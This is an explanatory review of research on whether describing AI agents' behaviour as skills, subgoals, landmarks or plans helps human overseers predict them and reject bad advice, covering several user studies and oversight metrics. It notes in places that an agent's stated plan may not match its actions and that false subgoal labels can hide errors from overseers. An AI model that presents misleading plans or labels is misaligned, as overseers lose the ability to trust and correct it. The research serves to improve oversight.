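# Does breaking an agent's behaviour into skills, subgoals or plans help people oversee it?

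## What does it mean to break behaviour into parts, and what would count as helping?

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, such as a program that plays a video game or a language model that books a hotel through a web browser. When mistakes could be serious, a person usually has to oversee the agent, which means watching it, guessing what it will do next, noticing when it goes wrong and stepping in.

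An agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach one goal, so watching every action is rarely practical. Designers and researchers therefore describe the behaviour in larger pieces, such as skills, subgoals or the steps of a plan. Any such description is a decomposition, whoever supplies it. People in the field widely assume that these larger pieces make an agent easier to understand and correct. This may well be right, but the assumption combines three separate claims: that people find the pieces easy to read, that the pieces describe the agent accurately, and that they improve what the overseer does. A description can be easy to read but false, or readable and true without making the overseer any better at stopping a mistake.

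### Actions, options and subgoals

For a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, the state is everything about the situation that is relevant to its next move, such as its position, its battery level, whether it holds a parcel and whether the door ahead is open. Its actions are the smallest choices it can make, such as rolling forward a few centimetres or closing the gripper. Its policy is a rule π that gives, for each state s and action a, the probability π(s, a) that the robot takes action a in state s. Most of this vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which the agent learns its policy by trial and error. After each action the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward in the long run.

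That picture has nothing that corresponds to "take the lift to the third floor". Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) added such a thing in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* and called it an option. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start, the policy π selects actions while it runs, and the termination condition β gives the probability that it stops in each state. In their open-the-door example, the option can start only where a door is present, its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and it terminates when the door is open. After each action, the robot stops the option with the probability that β gives for the new state, and otherwise takes another action from π.

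A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a higher-level policy can choose among both options and actions. Every such policy still produces a sequence of ordinary actions, but Sutton and colleagues point out that each action now depends on the option in progress as well as on the state. The delivery robot may reach the same corner twice, in the same state, and turn left while it runs "go to the lift" but right while it runs "return to the charger". Someone watching the robot will find this baffling unless they know which option is running.

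Knowing an agent's current option is not always enough to predict what it will do next, though. An agent can do better by breaking off an option midway when another looks more promising, and the 1999 paper includes a method for doing that. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), uses the term "call-and-return" for agents that run each option to its end. If the robot is not one of these, a display can correctly read "going to the lift" and the robot may still change course within the next ten seconds.

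A subgoal is a state or result that the agent is said to be working towards on the way to its final goal. In the options framework, the designer defines subgoals exactly, by picking a set of states G and giving each state s in it a value g(s) for how desirable it is for the option to end there. Training then looks for the policy that maximises the reward along the way plus the subgoal value at the end, with later amounts counting for less. Sutton and colleagues tried this in a small grid of rooms joined by hallways. For each option, the target hallway had a value of 1, and every other state outside the room, including the other hallway, had a value of 0. After the agent had moved at random for long enough, the learned values came close to the ideal ones. Sutton and colleagues took the subgoals as given and left open where they should come from.

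Language-model agents add two further objects, stated plans and traces. A stated plan is the list of steps that the model writes before or while it acts. A trace is the record of steps, reasoning text, actions and screenshots that a person can see during or after the run. A stated plan can look much like a list of options, but an option's policy produces the actions by definition, whereas a line in a plan is text, and whether it influences the next action has to be tested.

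### Where the pieces come from

An engineer can build the parts into the agent. Sutton and colleagues describe a handcrafted routine for docking a mobile robot at its battery charger. It applies only when the charger is in sight, and it ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. If the screen shows "docking", an operator can tell that the docking routine is running, but not whether it does what its name suggests. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a ready-made door-opening skill on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. The skill may fail while the screen still shows "opening the door".

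An agent can also learn its own options, through methods called option discovery. Learned options drive the agent's actions, so in that sense they describe it accurately. But they often have no name and are identified only by an index number or a point in an abstract space. Some methods require only that a statistical test can distinguish options by the behaviour they produce, which doesn't guarantee that a person would recognise any of them.

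A researcher working by hand, or a separate method, can also divide behaviour into parts afterwards by cutting the record of a trained agent into segments. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write that they know of no objective method for determining an agent's "true" subgoal, so researchers may have to pick states by hand and attach a reasonable label. In their toy environment, a soldier guards a villager against skeletons, and a reasonable label for one stretch of the soldier's behaviour is "go over the nearest bridge". The soldier's policy may contain no such subgoal, so the label can fit every recorded episode and still fail when the map changes.

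Finally, the agent can write the decomposition itself. How useful this is depends on how the written steps are connected to the agent's actions. Klissarov and colleagues mention a robot whose language model plans over named skills instead of motor commands. If each step it writes triggers a skill, the written plan is tied to the robot's movements. A web-browsing agent that writes a five-step plan and then chooses its clicks one at a time has no such connection, and it may not follow the plan at all.

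When a screen shows "fetch the parcel", what a person should check depends on where the words came from. For a built-in skill, they should check whether the skill works, and for a learned one, whether the name fits what it does. For a label fitted to data, they should check whether it holds outside that data, and for a written plan, whether the agent acts on it.

### Why anyone expects it to help

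An agent's behaviour is easier to understand when it is described in larger steps. Most people can't interpret the forces at a robot's joints, but anyone can understand "reach the stairs" followed by "descend to the first floor". Hundreds of small steps can also shrink to a handful of decisions. In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people may be able to follow an agent's reasoning at that level and correct it there. They also argue that segments make faults easier to locate, since one can check whether a segment was completed and then look for the mistake inside it. They make that point about how agents learn, but it should also apply to a person reading a log. These arguments give reasons to expect a benefit, but they don't measure it. Klissarov and colleagues also note that not every hierarchical method produces interpretable behaviour, and that abstraction in a program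 can hide important details as well as reveal the broad picture.

There is also evidence that people break their own tasks into subgoals. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) propose that people choose subgoals that reduce planning effort without making the result much worse. For example, someone going from work to the post office might head first for a familiar café if the route from there is easy to work out, even if the walk is slightly longer.

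To test it, they had people learn small networks of eight places, each shown as an icon on a circle, with only the connections from the current place visible. Participants made 30 longer journeys, with short filler trips in between. For ten pairs of start and goal, they then named a place they would visit on the way and, in a separate question, a place they would set as a subgoal (or the goal itself, if they would set none). The analysis covers 806 people and 30 different networks. People who more often named a subgoal had taken shorter paths, though the correlation was modest (r = −0.29) and does not establish that the subgoals were the cause. Where several equally short routes existed, people's stated subgoals agreed with the route they had taken 75.4% of the time, against 70.5% for a random choice among those routes, a small but statistically solid difference. People tended to choose subgoals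 with high "betweenness centrality", meaning places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places.

Overseeing an agent is more like watching someone else's trip than planning one's own. *Segmentation of dance movement* summarises Event Segmentation Theory, which holds that observers spontaneously divide any activity they watch into events, that doing so lets them anticipate what comes next, and that they update their picture of the event when their predictions start to fail. A decomposition that matches the divisions an observer would make anyway might therefore take little effort to follow.

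A machine may not divide a task into the same parts that people do. In simulations by Correa and colleagues, a subgoal at the midpoint of a route reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a method that wanders at random, so the best decomposition depends on the planner. Human-like subgoals can evidently emerge in a machine if it learns the right kind of task. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) found that small neural networks that learned to find shortest paths came to prefer routes through the same central places that people choose as subgoals. Networks that learned random routes, or routes that visit every place once, did not develop this preference.

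### What would count as helping

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". On this view, a decomposition helps if it changes what the overseer manages to do, which can be measured in several ways.

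The most direct test is whether people can predict the agent's behaviour. Gyevnar and Towers propose asking them for the agent's next action or next few actions, its next subgoal, or its overall goal from a list of candidates. If the display already shows the next subgoal, people can read the answer to that question off the screen, so it doesn't test prediction.

Error detection is the share of the agent's wrong outputs or actions that the overseer flags. Both Gaube and colleagues and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat it as a signal detection task. Performance on such a task has two measures, the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects). Overreliance is accepting an output or a piece of advice when it is wrong. If the overseer can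 only accept or reject, the overreliance rate is 100% minus the hit rate. People sometimes agree with an AI's advice because they already held the same opinion. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts, where the data allow, only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and calculates the acceptance rate separately for right and wrong advice.

An alarm also has to come in time. Noticing that the robot misjudged the stairs is of little use after it has fallen, and Gaube and colleagues add that the overseer needs the authority and the means to act. Another measure is whether the overseer's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the judgements they make with 80% confidence turn out right. If a neat plan raises someone's confidence from 70% to 90% while they are still right only 70% of the time, it has made their calibration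 worse, which an accuracy score will not show. The last measure is time taken, which Gyevnar and Towers describe as easy to record but very noisy.

Many studies use none of these measures and ask people whether they found the explanation clear or the agent trustworthy. Gyevnar and Towers object that such ratings inform researchers only about opinions. They still see a use for ratings alongside behavioural measures, which seems right, since people are unlikely to use a display they strongly dislike. But what people report can differ considerably from what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. How often people follow recommendations also doesn't measure whether they follow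 them when they are right.

### An invented example

Even a behavioural measure can mislead if it combines outcomes that should be counted separately. Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and an overseer accepts or rejects each one. Without the agent's plan, the overseer is wary and accepts only 50, but seeing the plan makes all the outputs look more sensible, and the overseer then accepts 80.

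| Invented figures | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 48 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 18 | 12 |
| Overall accuracy | 66% | 84% |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 60% |
| Overreliance | 10% | 40% |

Accuracy rises by 18 points even though the overseer misses eight errors instead of two. This happens because right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one, so being more willing to accept any output adds more correct judgements than it removes. Someone who accepted all 100 without looking would catch no errors but still score 80%, well above the wary overseer.

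Signal detection theory can separate this readiness from discernment. It measures discernment with d′, the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after each is converted to a position on a normal curve (a z-score). Without the plan, the overseer rejects 90% of wrong outputs and 40% of right ones, so d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.40) = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. With the plan, the rates are 60% and 10%, and d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, so the overseer tells right outputs from wrong ones exactly as well as before.

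Whether the plan has helped then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The plan prevents 24 needless rejections but lets through 6 more errors, so it helps overall only if a missed error does less harm than four needless rejections. That is probably true for a robot that sorts internal mail, but probably not for one that delivers medicine.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received an AI's advice either as a single recommendation or split up by type of input. Split advice is similar to a plan, but not the same. With the split advice, people overruled the AI measurably less often when it was wrong. Verbal explanations had a milder effect. They raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rate of overruling wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The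 overall score improved, but the paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

None of this makes overreliance inevitable. In one study in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the explanation that made the AI's error most obvious reduced overreliance to 0%, though the analysis was exploratory and confirming the result would require more participants.

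## Do people predict an agent better when it is described in skills or subgoals?

In simple games they probably do, though the evidence is thin for such a popular idea. In the most direct test, *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022), one group of people read a description of a game-playing agent's keystrokes and another read a description of its larger skills. Both groups were then asked how the agent could get from one situation to another. The group given the skills answered faster and was right more often. Other experiments have asked people what the agent will do next, which is closer to an overseer's problem, but they provide less evidence about whether describing behaviour in large pieces works better than describing it in small ones.

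### From recorded moves to "defeat Ganon"

The game is a small imitation of *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to defeat a monster called Ganon, get a key and escape through a door. The agent controls Link with five keystrokes. Four turn or move him, and the fifth picks up the key or defeats Ganon, depending on which he is facing. A list of keystrokes doesn't tell a reader what the agent can get done, because that depends on how well it plans. Verma and colleagues call the things it can get done its capabilities. Each capability has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A capability resembles an option without the policy, since it gives the start and the result but not the moves in between.

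To discover these capabilities, their program needs the agent (whose inner workings can stay hidden), a simulator for the agent to try things out in, and a vocabulary of facts that people understand, such as "Ganon is alive", "Link is next to Ganon" and "Link has the key".

The program first gives the agent random tasks, each to get from one situation to another, and records every state along the way. It then rewrites each state as a list of the vocabulary facts that are true in it. The vocabulary leaves out details such as which way Link is facing, so neighbouring states can have the same list, and the program merges those that do. Each remaining change between lists is a candidate capability. If Ganon is alive and next to Link in one list and gone in the next, the candidate's effects are the facts that disappeared ("Ganon is alive", "Link is next to Ganon") and the fact that appeared ("Ganon's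 cell is empty").

Next, the program replaces particular objects with placeholders, so that Ganon becomes "the monster" and his square becomes "cell2". It then merges candidates that look alike, so defeating Ganon in a corner counts as the same capability as defeating him by the door.

The preconditions are still uncertain, because a fact may have been true in every recording by coincidence. For each capability, a given fact may have to be true, may have to be false, or may not matter. The program takes two of these possibilities at a time, finds a situation in which they lead to different predictions, and has the agent attempt it in the simulator. For example, to find out whether the monster must be alive, it starts with Ganon alive beside Link and sets as the target the same scene without Ganon. The agent succeeds, which would be impossible if the capability worked only on a dead monster,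 so the program rules out that possibility.

In the finished description, which Verma and colleagues label C4, a player in cell1 who is next to an undefeated monster in cell2 can reach a state in which the monster is defeated, cell2 is empty and the player is no longer next to the monster.

People in the user study, not the program, gave C4 the name "defeat Ganon". All 43 in the analysis chose it from eight candidate phrases. They did nearly as well on the other five capabilities, although 16% chose "break key" for the description of picking up the key, and 9% chose "go next to wall" instead of "go next to door". Later questions in the survey called each capability by the name the person had chosen, so a few people saw a wrong name for a correct description.

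Verma and colleagues prove that the agent can do everything on the list, and that the list accounts for all the behaviour in the recordings. The proofs assume that an action always has the same result in the same state, that nothing relevant is hidden from the agent, that the vocabulary is rich enough to express the capabilities, and that the agent can move between any two states that the vocabulary doesn't distinguish. Few other decompositions come with such a strong guarantee, but it covers what the agent can do, not what it will do, a distinction similar to one Verma and colleagues make. For example, the rules allow Link to defeat Ganon and fetch the key in either order, so someone who knows all six capabilities still can't tell which he will do first.

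### What the participants had to do

The researchers recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned 54 to each of two groups. Everyone read the rules of the game. One group then read descriptions of the keystrokes and the other read descriptions of the capabilities, and both picked a short phrase for each. Everyone then answered five scored questions. Each question had a picture of the game at the start and another at the end, and participants chose which of five sequences would take Link from one to the other.

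The analysis covers 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. The capability group was faster on all five questions, and each difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). It also gave more correct answers. Accuracy matters more for oversight than speed, but the accuracy result is less certain because Verma and colleagues present those figures only in a chart and report a significance test only for the times.

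Verma and colleagues report 23 discarded responses, which would leave 85 people, but the two groups add up to 84. Going by the group sizes, 24 people were dropped, 11 from the capability group and 13 from the keystroke group. One person hardly affects the result. A bigger concern is that the people dropped had failed a question with the answer printed in it, which suggests that many of the recruits weren't reading closely.

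A larger problem is that participants could see where Link ended up and only had to find a sequence that would get him there. A person can solve that planning puzzle without knowing what this particular agent tends to do. An overseer predicting an agent's behaviour can't see the outcome in advance. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes a stricter task, in which people read a summary of an agent's policy and then predicted its action in states that the summary left out. However, that study's summaries used example states and actions rather than skills.

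The answer options also differed between the groups. In the sample question that Verma and colleagues print, the keystroke options run to roughly a dozen presses each, while the capability options are short lists of named skills. Link must also turn before he can walk in a new direction, so anyone checking a keystroke option has to trace his path carefully across the map. Some of the time saved must come from having less to read and trace. Shorter options are convenient, but they would save time even if the reader understood the agent no better.

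Two more features of the design favoured the skills. In this game "defeat Ganon" always works when its preconditions hold, whereas a robot's skill can fail halfway. The experiment also had no group that read only the rules, which already mention defeating Ganon, getting the key and entering the door. Such a group might have done as well as the capability group. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment, with or without changes to the design.

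### Predicting the next move in StarCraft II

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) asked people what an agent would do next. The agent played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training marines and attacking the enemy.

The explanations came from a graph of causes and effects. For example, barracks let the agent have more soldiers, and more soldiers destroy more enemy units and buildings. The researchers drew the graph's arrows by hand, and a program estimated the size of each effect while the agent trained. When a participant asked why the agent had built a supply depot instead of barracks, the explanation was that more supply depots were desirable because the goal was to destroy more units and buildings. When a chain of causes was long, the explanation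 included only its beginning and end.

The intermediate results in these chains are much like subgoals, but they describe the game more than the agent. A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that such a chain explains why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. The two reasons are the same if the agent plays well.

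Madumal and colleagues ran the study with 120 people, 30 in each of four groups. Participants watched five 15-second clips of the agent and, in the groups with explanations, could ask "why" and "why not" questions about its actions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action after each. A correct prediction scored two points, "I don't know" scored one and a wrong prediction scored zero. The maximum was 16, and someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8.

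| What people received | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Video only | 8.53 |
| Which variables an action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chains with the individual small actions added | 10.20 |
| Causal chains | 10.90 |

People given the plain causal chains scored higher on prediction than those given the video alone (p = 0.006) or the list of variables (p = 0.034). Counting only correct answers, they got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, against 4.2 for people with the video alone, a useful but modest gain. A program using the same graph predicted the agent's actions correctly more than 90% of the time, so people seem to have picked up only part of what the graph contained. For a simulated two-legged walker, the program was right only about 57% of the time, and explanations from a model that weak would probably help people much less.

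The two causal groups provide the most relevant comparison between large pieces and small ones. With the small actions added, the average was 0.7 points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.735). The study therefore supports giving people causes, but does not establish that leaving out the small steps helped them.

Participants also rated their trust in the agent, including how confident they felt in it and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups, though with only 30 people per group, the study could have missed a small effect. People also didn't rate the causal chains significantly higher for helping them understand, even though they predicted the agent better with them. A researcher who relied on the trust ratings alone would have missed this improvement in prediction.

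The follow-up partly repeated the study with 90 people. It added a kind of explanation that names a later action the current one makes possible, for instance that training a marine enables an attack. The idea came from a preliminary study in which 30 participants wrote 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour. They mentioned later events more often than anything except the agent's actions and the features of the situation. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could train soldiers.

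Each participant in the main study went through three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation, and answered four test questions per scenario. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | Later action named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

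The advantage of causal chains over no explanation held up in the fighting scenario, which is closest to the original study, but did not clearly carry over to the other two scenarios. Even in the fighting scenario, the evidence is somewhat weak. The main test (p = 0.019) treats all 120 answers in a condition as independent, although 30 people gave four each, and a second test on people's scores gives p = 0.056.

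Explanations that named a later action beat no explanation in all three scenarios, and they beat the causal chain by a wide margin in the building task. This is the best evidence so far that people benefit from knowing what a step is for. However, the question in the building task was "What would you do next?", so the 81% measures how well people chose their own move, not how well they predicted the agent's. The new explanations also came from a different model and included extra details, such as an optimal number of units, so naming the later action may not account for all of the improvement.

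### Milestones that every run passes

A policy may contain thousands of branches for things that might go wrong, and a summary that follows only one of them will often be false. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) avoid this in *TLdR* by looking for landmarks, facts that become true on every successful run of the policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes landmarks as milestones.

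Their example is a digital assistant that plans a trip to catch a flight. The full policy covers many contingencies, but on every run the traveller reaches station #1, then the airport shuttle station, the airport and gate 10, and finally boards the plane. Boarding the plane is a landmark of the task itself, since nobody can catch the flight without doing so. If this policy always uses a taxi, being in a taxi is a landmark of the policy only, because other policies could get the traveller to the airport without a taxi.

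To find the landmarks, the program turns the policy into a simpler planning problem. For each state the policy can reach, it creates one artificial action that adds every new fact that might follow and removes none. Standard planning software then searches for facts that must be true at some point on every route to the goal. The method may miss some landmarks, but Sreedharan and colleagues prove that the ones it finds are real and in the correct order. The summaries can be very short. In one set of standard test problems, about a car that may get flat tyres, the policies reached 3,973 states on average but had only about six landmarks.

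A reader of such a summary can predict the order of the landmarks with certainty, as long as the policy succeeds, but learns nothing about what happens between them. The method also fails when there is very little randomness. If a policy always produces the same sequence of states, every state is a landmark and the summary is as long as the run. Sreedharan and colleagues recommend starting with the landmarks of the task in such cases.

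Their user study tested whether people pick landmarks when they summarise a policy themselves. Participants read about a travel policy or a parcel delivery policy and chose four facts out of 13 as good subgoals for a summary. The researchers excluded everyone who answered a factual question about the policy wrongly, which left 41 of the 60 participants. Of their 164 choices, 125 (76.2%) were landmarks. Random picking would have produced 46% for the travel policy, where six of the 13 facts were landmarks, and 38% for the delivery policy, where five were.

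This is good evidence that landmarks look like sensible subgoals to people. But nobody in the study had to predict what an agent would do, and no later study seems to have tested whether landmarks help people do that.

### Explaining an action by the goal above it

An older line of research works with agents whose goals are written into their code. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and goals, and the goals form a tree. A cooking agent might have "make pancakes" at the top, "make the batter" below that, and "break an egg" at the bottom. When someone asks why it is breaking an egg, the program can find the goal one level up, called the parent goal, and answer "to make the batter". In a BDI agent, the parent goal actually drives the action.

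In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Broekens, Harbers and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation on 30 people, using an agent that made pancakes. Ten people saw each action explained by its parent goal, ten by the belief that made the action possible, and ten by the next goal or action. They rated the explanations of 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness. The parent goal scored slightly better on average, but the best explanation varied with the action, and the next goal scored better for three actions. Broekens and colleagues concluded that the parent goal is the most important default, but that every action seemed to need at least one more element in its explanation.

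*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) later reached consistent results with a different method. It found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short, and that people particularly liked explanations that included what the agent valued. Both studies measured which explanations people preferred to read, so neither shows that the explanations helped people predict the agent.

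*Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) also measured performance. Sixteen people each worked with a software agent to collect six coloured blocks from a set of rooms in the right order, as fast as possible. They could not see the agent or look into other rooms, so they depended on its messages. In one session the agent reported what it saw and did, such as going to a certain room. In the other it also gave its goal, such as searching for an orange block there.

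The added goals made no measurable difference to speed, with teams taking 596 seconds on average with them and 593 seconds without (p = 0.95). But people agreed more strongly that they had a good idea of what the agent was doing when it included its goals, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7 compared with 5.1 when it didn't (p = 0.030). When the agent left out its goals, ten of the 16 people felt it gave them too little information.

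This is the reverse of the StarCraft study, where people predicted better without reporting that they understood better. Goals may still help teamwork, because completion times varied so much that a study of 16 people could have missed a real difference of a minute in either direction. Harbers and colleagues also suggest that the task may have been too simple, since people could usually work out the agent's reasons from its actions. Reading the longer messages may also have slowed people down. Goals might matter more with an agent that behaves oddly, and Harbers and colleagues propose testing one that is colour-blind or can't process certain messages. They planned further experiments, but there seems to be no published repeat of this comparison.

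### Measuring prediction fairly

Results like these strongly support Gyevnar and Towers's 2025 argument that researchers should measure what people do. They wrote that studies of explanation in reinforcement learning often have no human participants, and that answers to a questionnaire can change with the wording and with who fills it in. They think an explanation should be judged by whether it is "actionable", meaning that it can change how people behave. They also warn that an explanation can leave people with strong but false beliefs about an agent, which could make them worse off than people who had no explanation.

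Each of the recommended prediction tests has a weakness. The next action is easy to check, but people can sometimes guess it, and a single action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands. Researchers can test whether people recognise the overall goal by training several agents with different rewards and asking which one is playing, but this takes much more work. Subgoals fall between single actions and the overall goal, and predicting them could be the most informative test for long tasks. But if researchers label the subgoals by hand, they may grade people against subgoals the agent doesn't have.

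Gyevnar and Towers also recommend that every study include a group that gets no explanation. In some cases this group could get a plain description of the agent's next action, to test whether an explanation adds anything to that description. Madumal and colleagues had a no-explanation group, who saw only the video, but Verma and colleagues did not.

Recent studies only partly address this question. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries of an agent's policy with video highlights by having people rate both on a seven-point scale. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people rated a new kind of summary as slightly more complete than a baseline but not significantly better on any other quality. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) do ask people to predict an agent's next action, but people work it out from a simplified copy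 of the agent's policy, such as a decision tree, which they can consult while they answer. This tests whether people can apply the rules in front of them, and their answers are right about the original agent only where the copy matches it. The copy also contains no subgoals.

No experiment seems to have compared a subgoal description with another kind of explanation and scored people on predicting what the agent does next. A study in a restaurant game tests whether naming the subgoal helps people reject bad advice, which is a different skill from prediction. The missing experiment would not be hard to run in the Zelda-like game. One group could read about Link's keystrokes, another about his skills and a third only the rules, and all three could watch the same clips of an agent with its own habits. Everyone would then answer an identically worded question, such as whether Link will go for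 the key or for Ganon first.

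## Does naming the subgoal help people reject bad advice?

Naming the subgoal helped people reject bad advice in one of the two games in the main experiment on this question. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) had people run a simulated restaurant kitchen with help from a program that sometimes gave bad advice. Some people saw only the recommended action, while others also saw which meal it was for. In one game, the people who saw the meal avoided significantly more of the bad advice. They followed good advice about as often as everyone else, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all advice. But a subgoal label can expose only certain kinds of error, and the experiment included only bad advice that a label can expose.

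### The restaurant game

The game resembles *Overcooked*, an online cooking game. The player moves a chef between five stations (gathering ingredients, cutting, cooking, plating and delivering) and tries to deliver each meal by its due time. The screen shows the due times, the actions available at the current station and the state of every ingredient. The best order of actions is hard to work out because several meals may need the same ingredient and the chef can do other jobs while something cooks.

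A character called Manager Molly recommended the next action to the player. Her recommendations came from a planner, a program that searches for the best sequence of actions to reach a goal. Here the best sequence was the one with the least total lateness, which is each meal's delivery time minus its due time, added up over all the meals. Das and colleagues set the due times so that only one plan would deliver every meal on time. If the player ignored a recommendation, the planner made a new plan from the resulting situation.

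Molly's advice came in three forms:

| Form of advice | Example |
|---|---|
| Action alone | "Chop the tomato." |
| Causal chain | "Chop the tomato for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal." |
| Action plus subgoal | "Chop the tomato for the salad meal." |

A causal chain names what an action makes possible. For a shared ingredient, this can be a list of meals. For other actions, it is often the next small step, such as moving the tomato after going to a station. The subgoal version always names one meal. Das and colleagues defined the meals as subgoals in advance, and a program matched each action in the plan to its meal.

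To produce bad advice, the program replaced the best action with one for a different meal that should have come later. Following this advice always caused a delay, but the advice never looked absurd, because the chef would have to do that job eventually. About 15% of the faulty adviser's recommendations were bad. Das and colleagues chose that rate because earlier work on decision aids reported accuracies of 75% to 95%.

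The researchers recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded those who had just repeated actions until time ran out. That left 105 people, 15 in each of seven groups. One group got no advice. Three got error-free advice, each in a different form, and the other three got faulty advice in the same forms. Everyone played a tutorial and a practice game, then an Italian game and an Asian game of three meals each, in random order. The researchers warned people that Molly might make poor suggestions and asked them to identify these as well as deliver on time. Everyone played the fifth and final game without advice.

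### What people did with the advice

In the three groups with a faulty adviser, people followed the good recommendations at similarly high rates, but those who saw the subgoal avoided more of the bad ones. Das and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant in the Asian game but not in the Italian game, and they give the percentages only in a chart.

The table lists the significant comparisons, all of which favoured the subgoal labels.

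| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice avoided, Asian game | Action alone | t(42) = 2.80, p < 0.05 |
| Bad advice avoided, Asian game | Causal chain | t(42) = 2.95, p < 0.05 |
| Less lateness with error-free advice, Italian game | No advice | t(95) = 3.46, p < 0.05 |
| Less lateness with error-free advice, Asian game | No advice | t(101) = 4.00, p < 0.01 |
| Less lateness with error-free advice, Italian game | Causal chain | t(95) = 4.08, p < 0.01 |
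| Less lateness with error-free advice, Asian game | Causal chain | t(101) = 3.10, p < 0.05 |
| Less lateness in the final game, after error-free advice | Action alone, faulty | t(67) = 2.83, p < 0.05 |
| Less lateness in the final game, after faulty advice | Action alone, faulty | t(67) = 2.87, p < 0.05 |
| Stated preference | Action alone | t(54) = 6.66, p < 0.001 |
| Stated preference | Causal chain | t(54) = 3.50, p < 0.01 |

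People with subgoal labels rejected more wrong advice without clearly rejecting more right advice, which suggests they judged the advice better and weren't just more cautious. But with 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest rise in good advice rejected. The causal chains also added words and a reason to each recommendation, yet they didn't help people avoid bad advice, so the benefit seems to come from naming the particular meal. Players may also have avoided a bad suggestion for an unrelated reason, without recognising that it was bad.

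While people had advice, the reductions in lateness were all in the group whose advice was error-free. The experiment therefore doesn't show that avoiding more of a faulty adviser's mistakes helped people deliver their meals sooner.

In the final game, people delivered with less delay if they had earlier seen subgoal labels than if they had seen bare actions from a faulty adviser, even when the adviser giving the labels had been faulty too. Das and colleagues found this particularly surprising because everyone had already played four games by then. People may have learned from the labels how the work fitted together. However, Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over people who had seen causal chains, or over people who had never had advice, so people may learn nearly as much from unaided practice. A test across seven groups of 15 should have 98 degrees of freedom, a number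 that depends on how many people the test includes. The paper reports 67 for the final game, which would fit only about 74 people, and doesn't explain the difference.

A separate group of 20 people watched 25 short clips of the chef at work and chose the form of advice that best helped them understand the next action. They clearly preferred the subgoal labels. But every clip showed a good action, so we can't tell from these preferences whether people value the labels for catching mistakes.

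### Which errors a label can expose

Suppose the salad is due first and the veggie burger last, and Molly wrongly recommends chopping a tomato for the burger first. "Chop the tomato" looks fine because the salad needs one too. The causal chain also looks fine because it mentions the salad along with the other meals. But if the advice is "chop the tomato for the veggie burger", the player can check the due times and see that the burger should wait.

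Every bad recommendation in the experiment worked this way, as an action for a meal that should have come later, so a true label always contained the clue. That is probably why the labels helped. It is also why the result may not carry over to other mistakes, as these invented kitchen examples illustrate:

| Error | Example | Can the label expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable action, wrong purpose | Chopping for the burger while the salad is due | Yes, if the person knows which meal comes first |
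| Right purpose, faulty execution | Cooking the soup's broth for far too long | No, because the soup is the right meal |
| False label | Chopping for the burger under the label "salad" | No, and it hides the error |
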